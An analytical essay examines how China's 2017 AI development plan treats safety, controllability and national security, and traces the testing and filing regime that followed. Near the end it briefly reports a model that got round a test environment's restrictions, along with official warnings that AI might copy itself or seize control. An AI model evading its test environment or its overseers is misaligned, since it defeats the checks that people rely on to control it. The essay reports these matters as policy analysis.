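# Security and controllability in China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan

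## What the 2017 plan is and who was to carry it out

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*) is China's first national strategy devoted wholly to artificial intelligence (AI). The State Council, China's cabinet, dated it 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July as document No. 35 of that year. Its best-known goal is to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the text is about research, industry and public services, but in a few passages the State Council orders officials to keep AI safe and controllable and to study its effects on national security. How much can be inferred from those passages depends partly on what kind of document the plan is and on who was responsible for acting on them.

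### A plan, not a law

The State Council attached the plan to a short notice addressed to provincial governments and its own ministries and agencies, telling them to implement the plan conscientiously. The notice is not addressed to any company. The State Council's 2025 opinions on "AI Plus", a campaign to spread AI through the economy, open with the same list of recipients in the translation from Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy* (2025).

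Chinese legislation takes a fixed set of forms, and plans are not among them. Article 2 of the Legislation Law, in the English text of China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), covers laws, administrative regulations, several kinds of local regulation, and rules made by ministries and local governments. The State Council makes law itself by issuing administrative regulations. According to the Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2020), the government usually publishes a draft for comment and the premier signs an order promulgating the final text, whose title normally contains the word *tiaoli* (regulation).

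The 2017 plan has no premier's signature, articles, offences or fines. In it, the State Council mostly encourages, supports or guides companies. It tells officials to punish data abuse and invasions of privacy more harshly, but the plan itself creates no penalty for them. At a briefing hosted by the State Council Information Office (2017) on 21 July, Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, called the plan a "guiding document". A firm broke no law by ignoring it. The laws were to come later, and they have been slow. The National Law Review (2026) reported that the State Council's legislative work plan of May 2026 still listed comprehensive AI legislation as something to speed up.

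Officials still had reasons to follow the plan. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a highly incentivised "wish list". On their account, Beijing approves a direction and reduces the risk of local projects, then leaves the work to provinces and companies. Provincial leaders serve short terms and win promotion on economic performance, so they have good reason to spend on a field that Beijing favours. Tianjin set up a 5-billion-dollar AI fund at about the time the plan came out. Companies could pick the items they liked. The same incentives seem unlikely to work for the passages on risk, since holding a technology back does not raise a local official's growth figures.

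Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese digital policy who helped translate the plan, likened it to a Santa's list in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). He thought that several of its phrases were there only "to soothe ruffled feathers" in a bureaucracy that works by consensus, but did not say which ones. He also warned against dismissing the plan as paperwork, because officials spend real political capital on drafting such a document. A clause about security may therefore reflect a worked-out policy, or only some ministry's wish to have the word included.

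### Six parts and three steps

Part I of the plan describes the strategic situation, and Part II sets principles and goals. Part III, by far the longest, assigns six groups of tasks: scientific research, an "intelligent economy", an "intelligent society", military-civil integration, infrastructure, and a large state research project with smaller ones around it. Part IV covers money and other resources, Part V covers supporting measures such as law, standards and training, and Part VI covers organisation. At the briefing, Li Meng described the fourth task, military-civil integration, as strengthening AI's support for national security. So from the first day, officials could use "national security" to mean AI's usefulness to the armed forces as well as its possible dangers to the country.

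The goals come in three steps, each with a figure for the size of the industry.

| By | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) | Standing of Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion | In step with the world's advanced level |
| 2025 | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion | Some technologies and applications lead the world |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion | Leads the world overall; main world centre of AI innovation |

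Roberts and colleagues put the last core-industry figure at about 147 billion dollars. The drafters did not define "core industry", so the figures are less precise than they look. Each step lists its goals for rules after those for technology and industry. The plan calls for some initial ethical norms and regulations by 2020, an initial body of law and a capacity to assess and control AI security by 2025, and a fuller body of law by 2030.

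Little of the plan's text is about risk. One of the eight paragraphs of Part I is about it. In Part V, one of six sections covers law and ethics and another covers security supervision and evaluation. The security section, which contains the order to study national security, is roughly 460 characters long in a document of some 20,000, or a little over two per cent. Even counting scattered clauses elsewhere and a planned platform for security testing in Part III, well under a tenth of the document is about risk.

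### Why the State Council wrote it in 2017

Before the 2017 plan, China already had a three-year AI programme, issued in May 2016 by the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency. It was part of the government's "Internet Plus" policy of bringing the internet into every industry. The programme, translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, was much narrower than the 2017 plan. It ran only to 2018 and aimed at a market in the hundreds of billions of yuan. Its nine projects were mostly about products such as smart homes, vehicles, drones, wearable devices and robots. It includes cybersecurity and privacy as topics for technical standards, and cameras and alarms as products to sell. It does not mention national security, and none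 of its six supporting measures deals with the risks of AI. The State Council therefore did not take the 2017 plan's passages on control from this programme.

Li Meng gave the official history of the plan at the briefing. In July 2016 Xu Kuangdi and other academicians (members of the national academies) proposed a major state research programme on AI. The leadership quickly accepted the proposal and decided to have a development plan as well. The Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Chinese Academy of Engineering drafted the plan under Vice Premier Liu Yandong, with several hundred experts taking part. Both the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's innermost leadership, and an executive meeting of the State Council approved it. This is a higher level of approval than the label "guiding document" might suggest.

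He did not mention AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Outside accounts place that match near the start of the plan's history. More than 280 million people in China watched it live, according to Roberts and colleagues. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology and another of the plan's translators, argued in The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) that Lee's defeat and the AI strategies the Obama administration published in mid- and late 2016 appear to have partly prompted the decision. The match fits the timing better, because some of the American papers came out after the July decision and can only have influenced the drafting. Kania also points to a domestic source. In 2015 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, proposed a state-funded "China Brain" programme, which the plan resembles.

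In Part I, the State Council justified the plan by calling AI a new focus of international competition. It wrote that the main developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy for raising their competitiveness and protecting their national security. It said China's own position in both respects had become more complex, so the country had to plan for AI at the level of national strategy and seize the initiative. It also acknowledged gaps in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and wrote that China had far too few top researchers. It named no rival. When a reporter asked whether the aim was to challenge American dominance, Li Meng said the plan was not meant to challenge any country.

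The translators disagreed about how much of this to take at face value. In their joint analysis, Kania read the plan as part of a contest for technological leadership, while Creemers thought Beijing was focused on domestic problems, such as the cost of health care in an ageing country, with military modernisation as one goal among several. The order of Part I supports Kania's reading, since competition and national security come before the economy and public services. More of the plan's text supports Creemers, since the tasks in Part III extend to courtrooms, fish farms and care for the elderly.

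### The machinery in Part VI

Part VI assigned overall coordination to the National Science and Technology System Reform and Innovation System Construction Leading Group. A leading group is a committee of senior officials that settles matters cutting across ministries. This one was to decide on major tasks and policies, supervise the departments and push forward AI legislation. Under it, the Ministry of Science and Technology was to run the main research project with other departments and house a new office for implementing the plan. A strategy advisory committee would study long-range questions and advise on large decisions. The State Council also ordered annual and mid-term evaluations, and told officials to break the plan down into tasks, each with a responsible unit and a schedule.

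Creemers and colleagues thought this arrangement served the science ministry's own interests, since the ministry was losing influence and the plan tied AI to nearly every programme it ran. The choice of leading group also mattered, because a competing group oversaw the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Responsibility for AI therefore first fell to officials whose job was funding research.

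The ministry held a kick-off meeting on 15 November 2017. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* dates the advisory committee and the office, which included 15 ministries and commissions, to that meeting. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, date the office to two months earlier and count 15 agencies besides the science ministry. They also report that three military organisations had seats in the office. According to Kania, two of these were departments of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

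The advisory committee had 27 members under Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist who had led earlier research on AI strategy. Most were academics. Five came from companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, and one, Li Bin, came from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Besides the kick-off, CSET found Chinese press reports of only one event that the whole committee attended, in February 2019. The committee may have met more often without publicity, but these reports are little evidence that it steered policy.

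The plan took effect mainly through documents that other offices wrote to implement it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year action plan for the industry in December 2017, with more immediate guidance and some concrete metrics. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) provides it in English. The Ministry of Education followed in April 2018 with a programme for universities, and the opening lines of CSET's *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* say its purpose is to implement document No. 35. Funding also came through such a document. China's Ministry of Science and Technology offered about 560 million yuan for 22 research tasks in its call for 2020 projects, *科技创新2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*. Applicants in two of the four fields had to find at least two yuan elsewhere for every yuan from the state.

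Part of this structure no longer exists. In March 2023 the leadership reorganised party and state bodies (CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* gives the full scheme) and set up a Central Science and Technology Commission inside the Communist Party. The commission has since been the highest authority on science policy, and the science ministry reports to it, according to Qian's *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (2023). The leading group from Part VI is among the bodies that the government would no longer maintain, according to China Policy's *Details of new Central Sci-tech Commission revealed*. The ministry also lost its planning of high-tech industry to the industry ministry but kept the major state research projects, as People's Daily reported in *重新组建科学技术部* (2023). The AI project continued, and its office was calling for new proposals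 in November 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's summary of the notice, *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025).

### The security bodies and the word *anquan*

Neither the Central National Security Commission nor the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, appears in the plan. The omission may not mean much, because the plan names only one ministry, the science ministry, and groups everyone else, including the police and the industry ministry, under "relevant departments". The security services may have received tasks when officials divided up the work. Still, the State Council ordered research on AI's effects on national security without naming anyone to do it.

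The Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, is a Communist Party body that coordinates national security policy. At its first meeting, in April 2014, Xi set out the doctrine of holistic national security (总体国家安全观), which covers political, economic, cultural, technological and other fields as well as military ones. The doctrine puts political security first, which in practice means the party's hold on power. Under this broad definition, job losses, leaked data, online rumours and dependence on foreign chips can all become security issues. The 2017 plan does not name the doctrine either, and the Commission's own statements on AI came later.

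The word for security in Xi's doctrine, *anquan* (安全), is also the ordinary Chinese word for safety. It covers both freedom from accidents and protection from enemies, and the plan uses it in the terms for food safety, cybersecurity and national security. Translators have to choose between the two English words each time. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates *anquan jianguan* (安全监管) as "safety supervision" in the first section of Part V, where the subject is international cooperation on robots, and as "security supervision" in the heading of the fourth. *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), an English report from the state news agency Xinhua, uses "safety supervision" for the fourth section. The drafters gave no definition that would settle which sense they meant.

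## What the plan says about safety, control and national security

The State Council wrote about keeping AI under control in a handful of scattered sentences. It did not define its terms, so the best guide to their meaning is the surrounding text. The two most important phrases are "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), which occurs once in the Chinese text, and "secure and controllable" (安全可控), which occurs twice.

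### The passages in order

In Part I of the plan, China's State Council discussed risk only after international competition, economic growth and public services. It called AI a disruptive technology that might change the structure of employment, unsettle law and social ethics, violate personal privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. It expected far-reaching effects on government, economic security, social stability and global governance. It therefore required officials to reduce the risks as far as possible and ensure AI's "safe, reliable and controllable development" (安全、可靠、可控发展). In the Chinese text, the three adjectives describe "development", not AI systems.

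Part II addresses security and control in several short clauses. The paragraph on guiding ideology includes one on responding to risks and challenges with foresight (前瞻应对风险挑战). Under the principle that the market leads, companies choose their own technical routes, while the government handles security precautions and ethical rules, among other things. The goals for 2025 include a capacity for *guankong* (管控), or control by an authority. The State Council also told officials to balance encouragement with reasonable regulation. As they spread AI on a large scale, they were to ensure that China led in theory, held the commanding heights in technology and kept applications secure and controllable (应用上安全可控).

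The long Part III contains the plan's most ambitious research, but it barely mentions control of AI, apart from safety rules for robots and a planned platform for testing algorithms. The State Council set no conditions about control when it ordered work on mathematical models of general AI and on combinations of human and machine whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level.

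Part V has the most detail on these subjects. In its first section, the State Council asked for safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots, a system for tracing faults and holding people to account, assessments of AI's potential harms and ways of handling emergencies. In the fourth section, it ordered research on AI's effects on national security. It also told officials to watch employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term, and to keep AI's development within a secure and controllable range (安全可控范围). In Part VI, it told them to guide public opinion promptly so that the country copes better with AI's social, ethical and legal challenges.

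Jeffrey Ding wrote in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2018) that the plan marked the first time the Chinese government had outlined plans for AI safety measures, but that it gave no specifics beyond its targets for laws and security assessment. This criticism is accurate about the targets but a little harsh on Part V, which has a fairly long list of instruments.

### Who controls what

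The word *kekong* (可控) means "controllable", but the plan uses it without specifying who does the controlling. It could mean that people can direct or stop an AI system, that the state can limit the technology's effects on society, or that China does not depend on foreign suppliers, who might cut the technology off or tamper with it.

The plan gives little support for reading "controllable" as meaning that an operator can switch a system off, though readers who know the Western literature on AI safety will probably think of that first. It does not mention shutting a system down or overriding its decisions. It uses the phrase "human in the loop" (人在回路) twice, but both times in lists of research on combining human and machine intelligence, where the purpose seems to be better performance. Human control of the machine fits best in Part II, which says that applications must be controllable. Somebody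 should be able to stop a self-driving car, for example. The request in Part V for ways of handling emergencies also loosely supports this reading.

Reading "controllable" as state control of AI's effects fits Parts I and V much better. In Part I, the formula comes right after the list of effects on jobs, law, privacy and international relations. In Part V, the sentence that ends with "secure and controllable" begins with awareness of risk and goes on to employment and social ethics. Its verb is *guizhi* (规制), "to regulate", and governments, not machine operators, regulate the development of a whole technology.

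Li Meng, the vice minister of science and technology, used "controllable" in the same way at the State Council Information Office briefing. A reporter asked how the government would handle the problems of fast-moving AI, such as the row over a Baidu driverless car on Beijing's Fifth Ring Road. Li replied that AI's effects on the economy and society were on the whole controllable (影响是可控的). His examples were jobs and social ethics, not the car. He argued that technology had always created far more jobs in the long run than it destroyed. In their part of the analysis by Creemers and colleagues, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster likewise linked the three-part formula to risks for governance, economic security and social stability.

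### "Secure and controllable" before 2017

The argument that "controllable" refers to foreign suppliers depends on how the phrase "secure and controllable" was used before the plan. After Edward Snowden disclosed American surveillance in 2013, Chinese officials grew more wary of American hardware and software. In September 2014 the banking regulator and three other agencies told banks that at least 75 per cent of the information technology they used should be "secure and controllable" by 2019. More detailed rules in December required suppliers, among other things, to file source code with the regulator.

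American business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, protested in a letter to the Chinese leadership in January 2015. They saw the bank rules as part of a trend towards shutting out foreign products in the name of cybersecurity. The regulator suspended the rules that April.

The phrase "secure and controllable" soon entered national legislation. China's legislature passed a new security law on 1 July 2015, available in English as DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). Article 25 requires the state to make core network technologies, critical infrastructure, and the information systems and data of important fields secure and controllable. Article 24, on innovation, uses a different phrase, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), for the more demanding goal of strategic technologies that China develops and controls itself.

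Foreign companies remained worried because, without a clear definition, an official could easily treat "secure and controllable" as a synonym for "Chinese". In August 2016 more than 40 business groups from several countries wrote to Premier Li Keqiang to object to draft rules for insurers and to the draft Cybersecurity Law. The final Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 June 2017. It promotes network products that are "secure and trustworthy" (安全可信), but requires a security review when operators of critical infrastructure buy products that may affect national security.

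The Cyberspace Administration's trial rules for these reviews took effect on the same day, five weeks before the date on the AI plan. They come close to an official explanation of controllability. On paper, a Chinese supplier could also fail a review, because reviewers were to consider whether an outsider could take over or interrupt a product, whether its supply chain was safe, and whether the supplier could collect users' data unlawfully or exploit their dependence on the product.

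The science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, which helped draft the AI plan, must have known this history because they were among the agencies behind the 2014 instructions to banks. Creemers wrote in the joint analysis that Beijing also saw reliance on foreign technology as a security risk, and the technological gaps that the State Council listed in Part I give that worry some basis. In Part II, "secure and controllable" comes directly after the demand that China hold the commanding heights in technology. A manager choosing between a Chinese and an American chip could reasonably take the phrase as advice to buy the Chinese one.

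The plan never uses the phrase *zizhu kekong*. Where the drafters wanted Chinese technology, they said so plainly, as in their call for China's own technology platform for self-driving cars. They also encouraged foreign AI companies to open research centres in China and made open-source development one of the plan's principles. Reading "controllable" as a procurement term makes little sense in Part V, because replacing foreign suppliers would do nothing about unemployment or social ethics. In Parts I and V, the word most likely means that the state can contain AI's effects. In Part II all three meanings are possible, and the drafters may have been content to leave the term ambiguous.

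Li Meng's briefing shows how ambiguous these terms are. He praised drones that were *zizhu kekong*, in contrast to those that a person steers by remote control. In the National Security Law, the phrase refers to technology under China's own control. But *zizhu* can describe either a self-reliant country or a self-directing machine, and Li seems to have meant drones that fly autonomously and remain controllable. The State Council used "secure and controllable" again in its "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, without defining it in that passage.

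### "Robot alienation"

The plan comes closest to the idea of machines escaping control in the first section of Part V. That section tells officials to study major problems common to all countries, such as safety supervision and *jiqiren yihua* (机器人异化), which DigiChina translated as "robot alienation".

*Yihua* literally means becoming different or alien. It is also the usual Chinese term for Marx's concept of alienation, in which the things workers make become a hostile power over them. The word could describe a robot that turns against its makers or people whom robots have displaced. In an online discussion of the article by Creemers and colleagues, one reader who knew Chinese guessed that the drafters meant robots developing alien values. Another passed on a friend's suggestion that they meant people losing their jobs to robots. The first reader searched for the expression and found few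 uses of it outside the plan, so it had no established meaning.

The phrase "robot alienation" seems more likely to refer to alien values. It appears next to safety supervision in a sentence about global governance, and the plan discusses job losses elsewhere, in plain language, as a matter of retraining. Even on this interpretation, the plan only makes robot alienation a subject for international research, with no deadline, responsible agency or domestic rule.

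Officials probably thought they had plenty of time. At the briefing, Li Meng said that experts around the world generally did not expect "strong AI", with abilities very close to a human's, until around 2050, and only after a breakthrough in brain science. That is two decades after the plan's final target date. Others in China were already discussing how to control AI. Ding's report for the Future of Humanity Institute describes a book by the Tencent Research Institute and others, published in November 2017, that discussed the Asilomar principles for beneficial AI in detail and called for "controlling spells" on the technology. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI has entered Chinese policy discussion only recently and through non-binding documents.

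### National security as a purpose and as a worry

The State Council's plan uses the term "national security" (国家安全) eight times, but seven of those uses do not refer to a danger from AI.

Four of the references to national security are in Part I, three in the paragraph on international competition and one in a closing call for AI to support national security. The danger described in Part I is that China falls behind other countries. The three references in Part II are about AI's contribution to national security, and in one of them AI is to contribute by strengthening national defence.

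Part III covers the practical side of safety and security, mostly using other terms. In the military section, the State Council called for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. In the section on public security, it asked for police products that combine sensors, video analysis and biometric identification, for use against terrorism and new kinds of crime. The same section covers food safety, earthquakes and floods, all of which fall under *anquan* in its broad sense.

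In Part I of the plan, the State Council wrote that AI could detect changes in the thinking and psychology of groups in good time, and called it irreplaceable for keeping society stable. In the next paragraph, it described AI as a possible threat to stability and personal privacy. The drafters did not discuss whether monitoring the psychology of groups might itself invade privacy. This was already a practical concern, because the authorities were using facial recognition to track down criminals and dissidents, as Kania noted in the joint analysis.

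The eighth case, in the first sentence of Part V's section on supervision, is the exception. There the State Council ordered research and assessment of AI's influence on national security and on *baomi* (保密), the protection of secrets. "Influence" (影响) could include benefits, but the drafters presumably meant harm, since the section is about supervision and risk. They gave no examples. The mention of secrets suggests they were concerned about leaks and espionage at least as much as about misbehaving AI systems.

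### What the translations change

People who read the plan in English rely on translators' word choices in these passages. Besides DigiChina's translation, there is one from the Foundation for Law and International Affairs, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The table compares the two where the wording affects the argument.

| Passage | Chinese | Close translation | DigiChina | Foundation for Law and International Affairs |
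|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part I | 法律与社会伦理 | law and social ethics | "legal and social theories" | "law and social ethics" |
| Part II, guiding ideology | 前瞻应对风险挑战 | respond to risks and challenges with foresight | missing | "foresee the risks and challenges" |
| Part II, 2025 goals | 安全评估和管控 | safety/security assessment and control | "security assessment and control" | "safety assessment and control" |
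| Part II, deployment | 安全可控 | safe/secure and controllable | "secure and controllable" | "safe and controllable" |
| Part V, supervision | 安全可控 | safe/secure and controllable | "secure and controllable" | "safe" |
| Part V, supervision | 国家安全和保密 | national security and secrecy | "national security and secrecy protection" | "national security" |

DigiChina's "theories" looks like a slip for "ethics", since the Chinese words *lunli* (伦理, ethics) and *lilun* (理论, theory) look like each other in reverse. The translators had "social ethics" right in Part V, but a reader who stops after Part I will miss that ethics was among the first risks the State Council named. The missing clause in the guiding ideology has a similar effect, because that paragraph sets the political direction for the rest of the plan. Without the clause, that direction consists of growth, national power and security, and the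 response to risk seems to be an afterthought added in later sections.

The choice between "safety" and "security" is harder. DigiChina's translators wrote "safety risks" in Part I but preferred "security" in the passages on assessment and control in Parts II and V. A commenter in the online discussion of the joint analysis complained that the translators had not considered the context, and retranslated the section on supervision with "safe and controllable". "Safe" is probably better where the stated worries are jobs and ethics, since English readers associate "secure" with hackers and spies. But using "safety" throughout would be wrong, because the same section also covers state secrets and cybersecurity.

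The Foundation for Law and International Affairs translation avoided most of these problems but left out "controllable" in Part V, which removes the clearest evidence of what the word meant. It also left out secrecy. A provisional Japanese translation by the Beijing office of NEDO, a Japanese government agency for energy and industrial technology, kept both. It used the ordinary Japanese word for safety (安全) in references to supervision and certification, and the English loanword "security" for the protection system and early warning. It kept the two characters of *yihua* in their Japanese form, which leaves Japanese readers to work out what "robot alienation" means.

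## The supervision and testing system the plan ordered

In the fourth section of Part V, which is a single paragraph, the State Council told officials to build a system for supervising and assessing AI. Officials have since built much of it, mostly for services that generate text and images for the public. The binding rules came from the internet regulator and do not cite the plan.

### The orders in Part V

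China's State Council ordered a study of AI's influence on national security and state secrets. It also called for a protective system covering people, technology, equipment and management, and for a mechanism to monitor AI security and give early warning (安全监测预警机制).

The plan called for an open and transparent regulatory system with two tiers, accountability for design (设计问责) and supervision of use (应用监督), which were to carry equal weight. Together they were to cover the whole process, from algorithm design through product development to use. A company could therefore have to answer for a badly designed algorithm as well as for what happened after launch.

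Finally, the State Council ordered officials to develop test methods and indicators for AI's complexity, risk, uncertainty, explainability and possible economic impact, to build test platforms that serve several fields, and to promote security certification. A box in Part III describes one such platform, with public data, standard test datasets and tools for assessing the security of algorithms. The State Council wanted the armed forces and civilian users to share all the platforms in the box.

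The plan aimed for China to have a capacity for AI "security assessment and control" (安全评估和管控能力) by 2025. The word for control, *guankong*, combines the characters for managing and controlling. Officials use it for traffic, borders and epidemics, where an authority sets limits and enforces them. The State Council did not say how this capacity would be measured or who should have it, though the word suggests the government.

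### The documents that cite the plan

The industry ministry acted first, issuing an action plan in December 2017 that gives implementing the State Council's plan as one of its purposes (translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*, 2018). By 2020 the ministry wanted a third-party pilot platform for testing AI products and a basic security platform that could track threats, run tests, share information about attacks and respond to emergencies. These two platforms are the closest match to the platform in Part III, but the ministry was mainly concerned with hacking, and its examples were smart cars and smart homes.

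The office that the State Council had created to implement the plan set up an expert committee on AI governance. In June 2019 the committee published eight principles, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019). The fifth, on safety and controllability, repeats the 2025 target word for word. The committee addressed it to everyone involved in developing AI and put it beside a call for more robust systems. Companies now seemed to share a task that the plan had apparently left to the state. The committee also asked for continuing research on the risks of more advanced future AI.

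The committee's ethical norms, *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (September 2021), cite the plan in the opening line. Article 8 asks those who manage AI to monitor and assess risks and set up effective early warning, in wording close to Part V of the plan. Article 3 goes beyond the plan by giving people the right to halt an AI system at any time and requiring that AI always remain under human control. The committee attached no penalties to either document.

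### The rules with legal force

Rules issued by the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies took effect in March 2022. They cover recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos or rank search results. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, summarise the rules in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. Companies whose algorithms can sway public opinion or mobilise people must file them with the regulator and carry out a security assessment. Companies may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices, and they must let users turn off personalised recommendations.

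In August 2023, the Interim Measures for generative AI extended filing and assessment requirements to public chatbots and image generators. Both the Interim Measures and the earlier rules are based on China's cybersecurity, data and personal-information laws.

The missing citation proves little by itself, because Chinese regulators normally cite laws as the basis for their rules, and the plan is not a law. But the criterion for who needs an assessment, which is influence on public opinion, also has a separate origin. The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security had applied it to forums, blogs and livestreams since 2018. When chatbots arrived, regulators seem to have extended to them an assessment they already used to control what people read online.

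| Document | Issued by | Force | Link to the 2017 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry action plan, 2017 | Industry ministry | Policy | Cites it |
| Governance principles, 2019 | Committee under the plan's office | Voluntary | Repeats the 2025 target |
| Ethical norms, 2021 | Committee under the plan's office | Voluntary | Cites it |
| Algorithm rules, 2022 | Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies | Binding | Resembles it |
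| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies | Binding | Resembles it |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | National cybersecurity standards committee | Voluntary | Resembles it |
| Standard GB/T 45654-2025 | National standards authorities | Recommended | Resembles it in part |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment, in force 2026 | National legislature | Law | Resembles it |

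The amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closest to putting Part V into national legislation. Its new article on AI commits the state to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and assessment, and security supervision, and to supporting research and computing power. The article is a statement of policy and imposes no specific duties on companies.

### How a company launches a chatbot

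The main guide for a Chinese company that has trained its own model and wants to open a chatbot to the public is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. CSET translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" marks a recommended standard, but the drafters wrote it to support filing, so a company that ignores it risks trouble when it files. The drafters included DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and a police research institute. Their own English title uses "security", but CSET's translators mostly chose "safety" because they thought the drafters were more concerned with accidents than with sabotage.

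The company first samples each source of training data and rejects any in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Later it writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The risks include content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and harm to other people's rights. For sensitive uses such as medicine, they also include inaccurate or useless answers. The company must also write two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the chatbot should refuse and one of questions it should answer.

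| Test | Smallest sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Chatbot's answers, checked by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Chatbot's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
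| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

A chatbot can thus give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 test questions and still pass. A company cannot pass by making a general chatbot avoid politics altogether, because the test limits refusals on questions the chatbot should answer, and these must include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

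The company may assess itself or hire an outside assessor. It then applies through its local cyberspace office, and the national regulator completes the filing. A company that connects its app to a model already on file needs only a local registration. Either way, the app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to the Cyberspace Administration's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). It must also label generated content, as Beijing's authorities reminded companies in Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

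Once the chatbot is running, the company does most of the day-to-day supervision of its use. It monitors what users type to catch attacks on the model and to suspend users who keep entering prohibited material. It employs enough monitoring staff for the size of the service and handles complaints from the public. It has to update its list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords every week and its question banks every month. It repeats the safety assessment after an important update to the model.

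By 31 October 2026 the regulator had 1,245 generative AI services on file, and local offices had registered another 955 applications. At the end of 2025 the figures were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The system can evidently process large numbers of products, but it is harder to tell how strict it is because the public lists give no test scores. CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce the standard's more stringent requirements when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

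The procedure fits the two tiers of Part V reasonably well. Checks on data and models before launch hold a company accountable for design, and monitoring after launch covers use. But these duties apply only to companies that offer a service to the public. The 2023 measures do not cover a laboratory that keeps a powerful model for its own research, even though the State Council wanted supervision to begin with the design of the algorithm.

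### Dangers the tests leave out

None of the standard's 31 risks covers a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or to evade its operators' control. The list includes "endangering national security", but as a type of content, next to incitement to subvert state power and damage to the national image. An assessor might count weapon-making instructions as promoting terrorism or endangering health, but that would not measure how much real help the model could give.

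The drafters gave priority to political content and discrimination, which account for 850 of the 1,130 test questions that the quotas require. Each of the 17 political and discrimination risks needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 risks needs at least 20. A companion standard on training data has a similar emphasis. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* notes in its introduction to a draft of that standard that the drafters counted censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety.

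In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The question banks in the Chinese standard are not designed to reveal that kind of behaviour.

The AI Safety Governance Framework, issued under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance in September 2024, warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, issued a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines told developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour,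 and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These documents come much closer than the chatbot tests to what Western researchers mean by AI safety. However, the framework is voluntary, and China has no public pass mark for dangerous capabilities comparable to the 90 per cent pass mark for content.

Other test standards do not fill the gap. *人工智能 大模型 第2部分:评测指标与方法* (2025), a standard from February of that year, has metrics for how well large models understand and generate material. Buyers can use these metrics to compare products, but a dangerous model could also score high. Security certification has also had a minor role. A company needs a filing number to launch a public chatbot but does not need a safety certificate.

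The order to study national security has left fewer public traces than any other order in Part V. Much of that work may be secret because it also covers state secrets, so the lack of public evidence does not show that the work wasn't done. The security services do follow the subject. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. But outsiders cannot check what the studies covered or whether their findings influenced any of the rules.

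### Whether China met the 2025 target

China largely met the target for public chatbots, though only just. By the end of 2025 it had a working register, a two-month-old national standard and a regulator that could keep a service from the public. But the State Council's target covered AI as a whole, and the case that China met it is much weaker.

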